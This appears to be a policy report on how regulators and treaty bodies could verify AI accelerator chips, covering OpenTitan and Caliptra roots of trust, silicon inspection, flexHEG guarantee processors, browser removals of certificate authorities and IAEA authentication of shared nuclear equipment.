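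A platform certificate can include the result of an official security evaluation of the server's own root of trust, but not of the accelerator's. The 2020 format also lets the issuer enter the status "designed to meet", which means only that the maker was aiming for the standard. A completed evaluation would be better evidence, though some products containing the Infineon library that generated weak keys had passed one.

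## Open-source security chips and transfer of ownership

Chipmakers usually keep the design of a root of trust secret, so outsiders cannot check it. With an open-source root of trust, anyone can read the circuit design and the firmware, and the buyer may be able to install its own keys. Two notable examples are OpenTitan, which is mainly a separate security chip for a computer's circuit board, and Caliptra, a block of circuitry that companies build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips.

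### OpenTitan's two sets of keys

The OpenTitan project publishes its hardware source code, firmware, tests and documentation. It divides control of each chip between the maker and the owner, and the chip has an identity key for each of them.

The *Creator Identity* is a key created at the factory. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* explains that the maker certifies this key, and that the certificate includes fingerprints of the first two stages of start-up code. The *Owner Identity* comes from a random secret that the chip generates when it gets a new owner. The chip uses the Creator Identity to certify the Owner Identity, so a verifier can follow the chain of certificates from the owner's key to the maker's root.

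The software is divided similarly. The first stage of start-up code is permanent, while the second can change after manufacture, but OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* specifies that only the maker can sign a new version. The second stage checks the owner's bootloader against the owner's keys, and the bootloader then checks the operating system kernel.

### How a chip changes hands

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* sets out the procedure:

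1. The current owner erases its secrets and sends the chip a signed unlock command. The chip's attestations then describe it as unlocked and no longer name an owner.
2. The new owner creates keys for signing software, for unlocking the chip and for endorsing whoever owns it next.
3. The current owner signs the new owner's public keys. The maker can sign them instead, though OpenTitan expects this to be rare.
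4. The new owner loads the signed keys and restarts the chip. The second-stage code checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip generates a new secret for the Owner Identity and stores the new keys. It keeps the old owner's keys for now, in case there is a problem with the new ones.
6. The chip restarts with the new owner's software. If the signature on that software is valid, the chip disables the old keys and locks itself to the new owner.

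The maker can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that already has one. An owner can therefore stop the maker from taking control of the chip, as long as the second-stage code enforces the lock. The maker signs that code and could produce a version that ignores the lock, although someone would still have to load it onto the chip. The maker can also sell chips whose owner is fixed, so a regulator should check which kind it is getting.

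In most data centres the operator would own the chip, which does not help a regulator that distrusts the operator. The regulator or treaty body would have to own the chip while it sat in the operator's building. A draft protocol from OpenTitan has settings that would suit this. The owner can choose a mode in which the unlock key cannot be used to transfer the chip to anyone else. The owner can also keep its main key offline and require several people to approve each use, and under a treaty those people could come from different countries. However, a chip can enter an error state in which it has no owner and cannot accept one, and the company that configured the product then has to intervene.

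### Whether an owner can endorse without the maker

An OpenTitan chip's owner can certify the Owner Identity with its own certificate authority as soon as it takes ownership. A verifier that stores the owner's root key as a trust anchor can then accept the chip's reports without checking the maker's certificate.

The owner still depends on the maker in other ways. It needs to know that the chip is genuine before taking over, so in Open Se Cura, an open-source project with the same ownership scheme, the prospective owner first validates the chip through the maker's certificate. The maker's second-stage code also generates the secret used to derive the owner's key. OpenTitan's design calls for the owner to keep a register linking each Owner Identity to a Creator Identity, so that the owner can respond if the maker revokes a chip.

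A buyer could avoid relying on the maker's certificate by having its own chips made. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says users may buy OpenTitan from a supplier or manufacture it themselves. A treaty body that had a foundry produce a batch would be both maker and owner, but it would have to trust the foundry.

An open-source security chip placed beside an NVIDIA GPU would attest only to itself and the firmware it checks, not to the GPU. The Open Compute Project warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip, for example by putting a device on the wires that carry firmware. This is one reason to build the root of trust into the accelerator.

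### Caliptra's maker and owner keys

A chip with Caliptra derives its factory identity, called IDevID, from a secret stored in its fuses, and the chipmaker certifies that identity. A second identity, LDevID, also depends on a random value that an owner can burn into spare fuses, so someone who copied only the factory secret cannot derive LDevID.

Under the specification, this protection depends on the owner not relying on the chip's factory identity alone when first registering the new identity, because a thief with the factory secret could submit a false LDevID at that moment. An inspector would therefore have to register the chip in person, with the server disconnected. The chip also has only 32 bytes of fuses for the random values, so a second-hand buyer may find none left.

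Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the maker and the owner, so the owner cannot run firmware that the maker has not approved. The maker likewise cannot run firmware without the owner's approval if the accelerator's fuses contain a fingerprint of the owner's key. If they do not, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file, and someone who replaced the file could supply a different key. The chip's attestation would reveal the substitution, because it includes the fingerprint of the owner's key. A regulator could therefore act as the "owner" and sign only the firmware it had examined. Each attestation would then show whether the chip had started with firmware the regulator had approved.

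An owner can also use its own certificate authority to certify one of the chip's keys. According to documentation from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra's code, the maker's certificate stays permanently in the first slot, while three other key pairs can receive new certificates. CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects Caliptra to adopt the Open Compute Project's procedure for local certificates. A verifier could then rely on the owner's certificate alone, as with OpenTitan, but the owner would have relied on the maker's certificate, an inspection or both when issuing it.

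| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip, or a block in a larger one | Block in a larger chip |
| Factory identity | Creator Identity | IDevID |
| Owner's identity | Owner Identity, new at every transfer | LDevID, new when someone burns another random value into the fuses |
| Firmware signatures | Maker signs the second stage, owner signs what follows | Maker and owner sign the same firmware |
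| Verifier can accept an owner's certificate alone | Yes | Yes |
| Owner can do without trust in the maker | Only by commissioning its own chips | No, because the maker designs the surrounding chip |

### Products in 2025 and 2026

OpenTitan chips began shipping in Chromebook laptops in March 2026. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes them, and Google expected to install them in its data centres later that year. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) announced a successor in July, with design work continuing into 2027.

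OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling for use inside larger chips. The project's timeline records that in October 2025 the company Rivos announced it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. Rivos' *From Silicon to AI Solutions* describes a data-centre platform with the company's own processors and AI accelerators. This is the closest known case of OpenTitan in an AI accelerator, but the announcement was about production, not sales.

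Caliptra has wider backing in data centres. According to its specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the chips they design for their clouds, and AMD in its server chips. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* reports that an open-source root of trust including Caliptra 2.0 is standard in Microsoft's 2025 cloud servers. No company appears to have named an AI accelerator on the market that contains Caliptra. NVIDIA helps govern the project, but this does not show that its GPUs use Caliptra.

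### Who governs the projects

lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts OpenTitan and offers paid membership. Google launched the project with lowRISC and other partners in 2018. The consortium's leading members also include the storage company Western Digital and the German security company Giesecke+Devrient, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025).

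CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that a committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three of the companies can pass a change and any two can block one. Their employees also do much of the work. All four companies are American, so a Chinese regulator is unlikely to see the committee as neutral. But anyone may copy the design, so China could build and maintain its own version without the committee's consent.

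### Independent reviews

In the Open Compute Project's review programme, S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a device's maker hires a security company from an approved list to examine the device's code. The reviewer publishes a short signed report with the firmware's fingerprint and the weaknesses it found. A verifier can compare that fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation to confirm that the chip is running the firmware the reviewer examined. CHIPS Alliance says that Caliptra's hardware source code, permanent code and firmware have all been through S.A.F.E. audits. The maker pays the reviewer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, but an open design lets a regulator hire a second reviewer without the maker's permission.

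Fraunhofer AISEC, a German laboratory, tested the security of OpenTitan chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how engineers etched and milled the chips to expose the silicon, then tried to disturb them with lasers and to extract keys by measuring physical signals. The test programs are public, so another laboratory can repeat the work. The evaluation led to several improvements, but the published summary does not list the weaknesses found. The laboratory worked with the design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so a rival state would probably want to run its own tests.

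These reviews test whether the design is sound and whether sample chips resist attack, but they do not establish that every chip follows the published design.

### From published design to finished chip

The public source code describes what the circuits should do. To manufacture them, a company has to turn the code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. This requires commercial software and component libraries that the foundry usually keeps confidential. Caliptra's specification excludes foundry integration, physical protections and analogue circuits. An inspector therefore needs the layout from the chipmaker as well as the public code.

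The inspector then has two comparisons to make. Software can confirm that the layout performs the same logic as the source code, which is routine in the chip industry. Comparing the layout with the finished silicon is harder:

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope | Destroys the chip; takes days or weeks and equipment that can cost over $1 million | Very small changes, and changes in chips outside the sample |
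| X-ray imaging | Time at a large research facility, and usually some thinning of the chip | Details below the image's resolution |
| Infrared photographs through the back of the chip | Cheap and quick, if the back is exposed | Changes much smaller than about a micrometre |
| Compare behaviour and power use with a chip already examined | Cheap enough for every chip | Functions that stay off during the tests |

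In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy published a test of the first method. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another looked for mismatches between the layouts and microscope images of the silicon. The second team found 37 of the changes and missed three, all in the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Current AI accelerators have much smaller features, so the method may miss more changes in them.

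In 2013 another group showed how a foundry could sabotage a random number generator without changing its wiring, by altering only the doping, the traces of impurities that determine how silicon conducts. The generator would still pass its standard tests, but an attacker could guess its output, which would endanger identity keys in the same way as Dual_EC. Later work found that electron microscopes can reveal some doping changes, though this takes extra effort.

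Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a function designed to stay hidden. If one particular 64-bit number triggers the function, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Inspecting only the root of trust takes far less time than inspecting the whole chip. Suppose a microscope records a million pixels a second, each 5 nanometres wide. The Open Compute Project puts Caliptra at about a quarter of a square millimetre, so imaging one layer would take 2.8 hours. NVIDIA's H100 covers 814 square millimetres, and one layer would take more than a year. Inspecting just the root of trust is therefore realistic, but the inspector must also follow the wires that connect it to the fuses, the clock and the rest of the chip, since a change there could defeat the root of trust.

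Destructive inspection also cannot provide certainty about the chips that remain in use. The laboratory needs a random sample from the operator's stock, because a maker that chose the samples could supply only clean ones.

### The closed parts of the accelerator

Even a perfect copy of Caliptra can sign a false report if the rest of the accelerator gives it false information. In what the specification calls passive mode, the accelerator's own closed, permanent code measures the first firmware and passes the result to Caliptra, which will sign it even if it is false.

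Version 2 added a mode in which Caliptra itself checks and measures the accelerator's firmware. This removes an easy way to cheat, but the firmware may still be secret. Caliptra also doesn't include the circuits that do the arithmetic and control the memory, which make up nearly all of the silicon in a chip like the H100.

### Guarantee processors for rival states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rely less on these closed parts. Its design, called flexHEG, puts the accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, whose design would be open source. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the signing keys and can permanently disable the accelerator.

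The guarantee processor could report, for example, that nobody had used more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, which the chip's owner might set alone or a group of states might have to approve together. Processors could be required to install an update every three months or so, and one that missed an update would stop the accelerator from working.

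Under the scheme, the accelerator's maker would no longer be the main endorser. In one version, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor in the network card, where it has access to the data passing between accelerators. They argue that this version does not require trust in the accelerator's internal workings, and that companies other than the accelerator's maker might be able to build it. States would instead have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, so Petrie and colleagues want every party to be satisfied with the monitoring of both supply chains. The parties would still have to check silicon, but the chip would be much smaller than an accelerator.

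flexHEG is still far from ready. Ansari puts on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, among mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. A single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once makers start work, accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If work began now, that would mean between mid-2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. Adding hardware to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect.

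### Objections on security and cost

A chipmaker could object that publishing a design helps attackers find flaws. The objection has more force now that AI can search code for weaknesses, which lowRISC cites as a reason for stronger memory protection in OpenTitan's next chip. But defenders can run the same searches, and secrecy did not prevent the attacks on AMD's and Intel's processors. Flaws in permanent code or silicon are the greater danger, because publication exposes them to everyone and the maker cannot repair the chips already sold.

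The layout is more sensitive than the source code because it contains trade secrets belonging to the chipmaker and the foundry. Caliptra encrypts the factory secret in the fuses with a key that is built into the circuitry and shared by a whole class of chips. An inspector who learned that key from the layout and could read a chip's fuses could work out the chip's identity secret. Inspections would therefore need a guarded laboratory and inspectors whom the maker accepted, and a rival state might struggle to meet that condition.

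NVIDIA's main public objection, made in its 2025 reply to Beijing, is to built-in kill switches. The objection applies to versions of flexHEG that can stop an accelerator, but not to a root of trust that only reports. A stolen update key or a faulty tamper sensor could disable expensive hardware that was being used within the rules. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that reveals tampering to be enough for verification alone, which avoids the most dangerous function, the ability to disable hardware.

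The cost depends on what a regulator asks for. Caliptra would occupy about 0.03% of a chip the size of the H100, and its source code is free, but engineering and testing would still cost money. flexHEG would need new processors and enclosures, and perhaps changes to cooling and repair. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

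## How browsers police and remove certificate authorities

Until accelerators with open designs are on sale, regulators have to rely on endorsers whose work they cannot check, so they need a way to penalise endorsers that make mistakes. Browser makers have long done this with certificate authorities (CAs), which they rely on to vouch for websites, much as a verifier relies on NVIDIA to vouch for its GPUs. In the cases below, browser makers stopped trusting a CA, unlike the earlier case in which Western CAs dropped Russian banks under sanctions.

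### Rules, audits and incident reports

A browser keeps its trust anchors, the CA keys it accepts by default, in a list called a root store. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a visitor to a site with a certificate from any other CA may see a warning. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each decide which CAs to include through their root programmes.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires that a certificate authority's (CA's) value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of keeping it. CAs must also follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together, and no single organisation can grant exceptions to it. Google may restrict or remove a CA that breaks the rules.

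The policy also limits how much depends on any one key. From September 2027, a CA may normally have only two root certificates in the store, and Chrome is phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a similar age limit. Before a CA applies to replace a root, the old root must certify the new one, so that browsers without the latest list still accept the new root.

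An outside auditor examines each CA at least once a year. The CA pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat paid theirs. A CA that breaks a rule must also publish a report explaining what went wrong, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can ask questions. By 10 November, 124 people were following the ticket for the latest case, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026).

### Certificate Transparency

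Certificate Transparency is a system that records website certificates in public logs, from which entries cannot be removed. Before issuing a certificate, a CA normally submits a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs.

The log combines the certificates' fingerprints in a tree, so that its operator cannot quietly delete or alter an entry. For four certificates with fingerprints *h₁* to *h₄*, the log signs

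*R* = H(H(*h₁*, *h₂*), H(*h₃*, *h₄*)),

where H is a one-way function. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies *h₄* and H(*h₁*, *h₂*), and anyone can recompute *R*. Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of ten million certificates needs 24 fingerprints, or 768 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If a dishonest operator showed people different logs, they could prove it by comparing the signed values of *R*.

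Logging does not stop a CA from issuing a false certificate. It lets a website's owner discover a certificate that the owner never requested.

### Ways to withdraw trust

Browser makers can block individual keys within hours or remove a whole root, but they also have milder options. In 2014, after an Indian authority issued unauthorised certificates for Google and Yahoo domains, Google decided to limit the Indian government's root to listed domains such as gov.in, according to Softpedia's *Investigation does not reveal full extent of the breach*. A year later, a company certified by the Chinese authority CNNIC created certificates for Google's domains. Google removed CNNIC's root but listed existing CNNIC certificates that Chrome would still accept, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015).

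Google now usually sets a cut-off date when it stops trusting a CA. Chrome rejects certificates issued after that date and accepts earlier ones until they expire, which the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* describes as an attempt to minimise disruption. Chrome dates each certificate by its earliest timestamp from a log, because a CA can backdate the certificates it issues. The Chinese authority WoSign did this to get around an earlier deadline for an outdated signature method, according to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*.

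### Four removals

In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked those it found, but did not warn the public. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites could use. Someone had been intercepting connections to Google with a false certificate, and investigators later traced about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers announced the removal of DigiNotar on 29 August. They briefly exempted certificates for the Dutch government, but withdrew the exemption after the government lost confidence in the company. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

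**Symantec.** In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found improper Symantec certificates in the transparency logs. Google concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue at least 30,000 certificates without adequate supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127 improper certificates. Because Symantec was one of the largest CAs, Chrome withdrew trust in two stages, in April and October 2018, starting with the oldest certificates. In early 2018 the engineer Arkadiy Tetelman scanned the million most popular sites and found about 103,000 that would stop working unless they changed certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

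**Entrust.** In March 2024, more than 26,000 Entrust certificates were found to lack a required link to the company's policies. The omission endangered nobody, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days, and it took much longer. Mozilla compiled a list of this and other recent incidents in May. In June, Google announced a cut-off for trusting new Entrust certificates, which it later set at 11 November. Existing certificates kept working, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to another CA, Sectigo.

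**eMudhra.** On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne reported that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from the Indian company eMudhra could be computed from the public certificates. Wayne proved this by signing a short message with each key, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) gives instructions for checking the signatures. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

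The keys dated from April 2025. Reuters' *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026) reports that two rounds of audits missed the flaw. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports the company's preliminary explanation that an error created a second set of weak keys and staff selected it by mistake. Google found no website certificates from these intermediates in the logs, so nobody could have used one to deceive Chrome, which requires logging. Software without that requirement lacked this protection.

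Chrome removed the eMudhra root above the weak keys but kept the company's other root while it asked how eMudhra handled its keys. The answers did not satisfy Chrome, and the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set a cut-off of 16 November for the second root. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) explains that the eight weak keys and eight sound ones came from the same session, in which staff handled private keys in a computer's ordinary memory instead of in secure hardware. An American group of customers with about 30,800 certificates had moved to the second root after losing the first, and apparently had to move again within weeks.

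| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Break-in, which the company kept quiet | Poor supervision of partners | Repeated rule-breaking and slow revocation | Weak keys and poor key handling |
| Who exposed it | A Gmail user | A researcher reading the logs | Mozilla and others following its incident reports | A researcher |
| Time from discovery to distrust | A day after the public report, six weeks after the company knew | 21 months to full distrust | About 8 months | Hours for the weak keys, 3–10 days for the first root, a month for the second |
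| Sites affected | Many Dutch government services; no firm total | About 103,000 of the top million | None at once; all customers at renewal | About 30,800 certificates |
| Existing certificates | Rejected within days | Rejected in two stages | Accepted until expiry | Rejected under the first root; under the second, accepted by Chrome until expiry |

Outsiders exposed the problem in at least three of these cases, and auditors exposed it in none. Chip regulators should therefore publish as much as they safely can instead of relying on a yearly audit of the chipmaker's factory. Browser makers also paid close attention to how a company responded. Entrust's omission was harmless, and eMudhra revoked the weak certificates within 14 hours, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). But neither company convinced Google that it had its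 systems under control.

Browsers gave Symantec far more time than DigiNotar, partly because someone was already using DigiNotar's false certificates against people in Iran. Symantec also had so many customers that removing it suddenly would have broken a large part of the web. A regulator would have even more reason to hesitate with NVIDIA, given its position in AI chips.

### Logs of device certificates

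A regulator could require chipmakers to log every device identity certificate when they issue it, and could reject any chip whose certificate has no timestamp from the log. Under a treaty between rivals, each side could run a log, and a chip would need timestamps from both. Existing chips would need no changes, because the regulator could store the timestamps on its own servers.

| Problem | What the log would reveal |
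|---|---|
| Two certificates give different keys for one chip | The duplicate, if both certificates include the chip's identifier |
| A thief with a factory key certifies invented chips | The extra certificates, if someone compares the log with production records |
| The chipmaker certifies chips for an intelligence agency | The same, unless the production records are false too |
| The maker backdates certificates to avoid a cut-off | The true date of logging |
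| Someone copies a genuine chip's key | Nothing |
| The chip has a hidden function | Nothing |

A website's owner can notice a certificate it didn't request, but a new chip has no owner to do this, so someone has to compare the log with independent records, such as the foundry's output and customs declarations. Suppose a chipmaker certifies 1,010,000 chips and sells a million, because 10,000 failed later tests. If a thief added certificates for 50 invented chips, those chips could easily pass as scrap. The maker should therefore also log each scrapped chip and let inspectors check a sample of them before they are destroyed.

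A log would also reveal how many chips the company makes, which is valuable to competitors. The company could publish only a fingerprint of each certificate, mixed with a secret random number, and show the certificates themselves to regulators. But then independent researchers could not test the public keys for weaknesses like those at Infineon and eMudhra. Publishing the keys would also help attackers look for weak ones, so the best compromise is probably to give several competing laboratories access to the full log.

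NVIDIA would need to log only one certificate per GPU, but AMD would also have to log the new certificates its server processors need after firmware updates.

### Why a chipmaker is harder to drop

A website can get a new certificate from another CA in a day, often for free. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, moved from eMudhra to another CA in November. Browser makers can therefore impose strict deadlines. For example, *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome will soon show warnings for sites that depend on certain older CA keys.

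If replacing a website certificate takes an hour of work at $100, replacing 30,800 of them costs about $3 million. If a regulator rejected 30,800 accelerators, with an assumed price of $30,000 each, their owners would lose the licensed use of $924 million of hardware. No other endorser could vouch for the circuits as well as their maker can, and the owners might have no comparable accelerator to buy instead.

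Website certificates also expire quickly. One issued today can last no more than 200 days, so every certificate that eMudhra issued before its November cut-off should expire by early June 2027. Accelerators and their certificates last much longer. A regulator that set a cut-off date for a chipmaker would have to keep trusting the company's older chips long afterwards, or find another way to check them.

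Withdrawing trust is easier with chips in one respect, because a regulator has only a few verifiers to update and can do it the same afternoon. With web certificates, many devices may never be updated. Reuters quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as warning that millions of older devices may remain at risk "for years, or forever" because they still accept eMudhra's certificates.

A chipmaker can see that its regulator would be reluctant to reject a whole country's accelerators, and this weakens the threat. Take the earlier example, in which reporting a problem costs the chipmaker $200 million and concealment has a 10% chance of exposure. Let *s* be the chance that the regulator carries out its threat and *F* the penalty. Leaving other losses aside, candour pays when

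0.1 × *s* × *F* > $200 million.

If total distrust would cost the chipmaker $20 billion but the regulator has only a 5% chance of imposing it, the expected penalty is $1 billion. A $2.5 billion penalty with a 90% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2.25 billion. If disclosing a problem would cost the chipmaker an amount between these two figures, the smaller penalty would make disclosure cheaper than concealment, while the larger one would not, because the chipmaker doesn't expect the regulator to impose it.

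### A graduated penalty for chip endorsers

A credible scheme should hurt the chipmaker's future sales more than its past customers. It could look like this:

| Finding | New chips | Chips already in use | Condition for lifting the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete incident report | Accept | Accept | A full report and an outside review |
| Certificates the maker cannot explain | Require a second endorsement | Inspect 10% of servers a year | A year in which the log matches production |
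| Concealed key theft, or no proof that the maker controls its keys | Reject any logged after a cut-off date | Inspect 30% a year; require a second endorsement for chips logged since the theft | New keys, created under outside supervision |
| Deliberate false certificates | Reject | Accept only with a second endorsement, after a grace period | A vote of the treaty members, or a new licence decision |

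The second endorser should be independent of the maker's sales, and an inspector should challenge each chip in person, as happens at enrolment. Otherwise the second endorsement would only repeat the first. The chipmaker should pay for the extra work through a central fund like the one in Gujarat.

Inspecting more old chips would make secret removals much more likely to be detected. Suppose an operator with 125 servers has secretly removed the accelerators from six of them. A random check of 12 servers has a 46% chance of including at least one of the six, while a check of 38 has an 89% chance. For a million chips in servers of eight, inspecting 30% of the servers at half an hour each would take 18,750 hours a year, or about 12 inspectors, not counting travel.

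Suppose a researcher proves in March that a thief copied a factory key the previous November, and that the maker knew. The maker had logged 600,000 chips before the theft and has logged 150,000 since. The earlier chips stay in use with more inspections, but the later ones need a second endorsement within six months, which would take about 12 inspectors at the same rate. The regulator rejects any chip logged after 1 June until the maker has new keys. Honest customers keep their machines, but the maker loses sales until then.

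A chipmaker that reports a fault itself and explains it convincingly should get the next milder penalty. Google likewise expects companies to commit to "meaningful and demonstrable change" after incidents, as it wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) when explaining why Chrome withdrew trust from CAs in Taiwan and Hungary.

The scheme works only for faults that new keys or inspections can address. If a chip has a backdoor, the regulator would have to remove that model from sensitive uses, however long replacement took.

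The regulator also has to be willing to act against the company. The Commerce Department might hesitate to block exports by America's leading chipmaker, while China might be too eager to block them under a treaty. Google can make such decisions alone, but rival states are unlikely to accept unilateral decisions from each other. When Google dropped the Taiwanese authority Chunghwa Telecom in 2025, the decision affected thousands of government and public-service sites, according to a report by Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state watchdog. The report also criticised the digital ministry's handling of the risk. A government that relies on a single endorser should arrange a second one in advance.

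A treaty could limit arguments about bad faith by tying the heavier penalties to evidence that anyone can check. Examples include two signed certificates that give different keys for the same chip, or a message signed with a chipmaker's supposedly secret key, like the one Wayne sent to the browser makers.

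## How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment supplied by operators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It cannot drop the country it is inspecting the way browser makers can drop a certificate authority they no longer trust. Its inspectors must reach independent conclusions even when the instruments they read belong to the plant's operator or to the state. A treaty body that relied on chips from a member state's company would have much the same problem.

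### Joint use and authentication

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. It defines joint use equipment as safeguards equipment that it has authorised for possible use together with a state, a regional authority or a plant operator (IAEA, 2022). For each case, a set of documents explains how the agency will keep its conclusions independent. Authentication measures assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular instrument.

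Sharing equipment with operators saves money, spares them some disruption and can reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, also describe the drawbacks. Operators who know exactly how an instrument performs, or who can see its readings, may find it easier to defeat, and outsiders may doubt the independence of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators often ask the agency, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Inspectors must treat the partner sharing the equipment as a potential adversary unless the IAEA's director general orders otherwise.

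### What each measure detects

Inspectors begin authentication by studying the design drawings and checking that the operator builds the equipment as drawn. This can expose both honest mistakes and hidden features, but not parts that someone swaps later. Once a shared instrument is in use, the IAEA must approve and install every software update.

The agency or outside experts then carry out a vulnerability assessment, looking for ways to defeat the equipment. They assume an opponent with the resources of a state, who knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. According to Tolk and Zendel, this opponent can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, may know of unpublished software flaws and can make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures. The assessment finds weaknesses but does not show whether anyone has exploited them.

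Calibration compares an instrument's reading with a known quantity. Inspectors can place a sealed radioactive source of known strength in front of a detector, or watch the operator add measured volumes of liquid to a tank. This detects a gauge that consistently reads too high or too low, whatever the reason.

The agency then seals the sensor and its cables in a case that would show signs of tampering. If inspectors find the seal broken, they know that someone may have reached the instrument, and they can check or replace it.

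Signing protects the data after it leaves the sensor. The reading must be signed before an adversary can change it, and a time or counter value prevents the replay of an old one. Signing lets inspectors detect altered, substituted and repeated data, but not an operator who brings a radioactive source close to the detector, because the instrument will correctly sign what it measured.

When inspectors have to use the operator's own sensor, they can branch off its signal before it reaches the operator's computers. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues) describes a long test of this method at the Springfields nuclear fuel factory in England. The inspectors need a true and complete copy of the data, as *Enhanced Data Authentication System* explains, while the operator needs to know that the branch will not disrupt the plant. Comparing the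 two streams reveals changes made after the branch, but if someone has rigged the sensor, both streams will contain the same false readings.

Finally, inspectors visit at short notice, bringing portable instruments or taking samples for their own laboratory. These visits can catch errors that the other measures missed, as long as the operator has no time to prepare and the independent measurement is accurate enough.

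In a design guide for reprocessing plants, the IAEA notes that it may not need to authenticate every sensor if the unauthenticated sensors' data agree with data from independent or authenticated ones. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings from the paper charts of 25 tanks. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) observes that falsifying many charts consistently by hand would have taken great effort. A computer could now produce 25 consistent sets of false readings in seconds, so agreement between an operator's digital records is much weaker evidence that they are genuine.

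### The arrangement at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was designed to recover plutonium and uranium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, share much of the equipment there. The inspectors have more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems.

Ehinger and Johnson describe different levels of independence for different tanks. The 12 most important have separate pressure gauges for the inspectors, which measure volume to within 0.05%. For another 80, the inspectors split the signal from the operator's gauges, which the IAEA considers less independent. The inspectors also supervised three full calibration runs for the most important tanks and at least one for the next group, and relied on the operator's calibration data for the rest.

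The operator also owns the system that takes samples from the tanks and sends them through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres a second. The inspectors installed their own detectors along the tubes to track each sample and record its travel time. A sample rerouted on its way to the laboratory would probably arrive late.

Under the IAEA's general rules, the operator may not open shared equipment unless an IAEA inspector is present, which can cause problems when the equipment breaks. The operator must also declare how much material it has before seeing the inspectors' measurements, so that it can't adjust its declaration to hide a theft within the margin of error.

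When the readings disagree, the inspectors calculate the relative difference,

(operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value,

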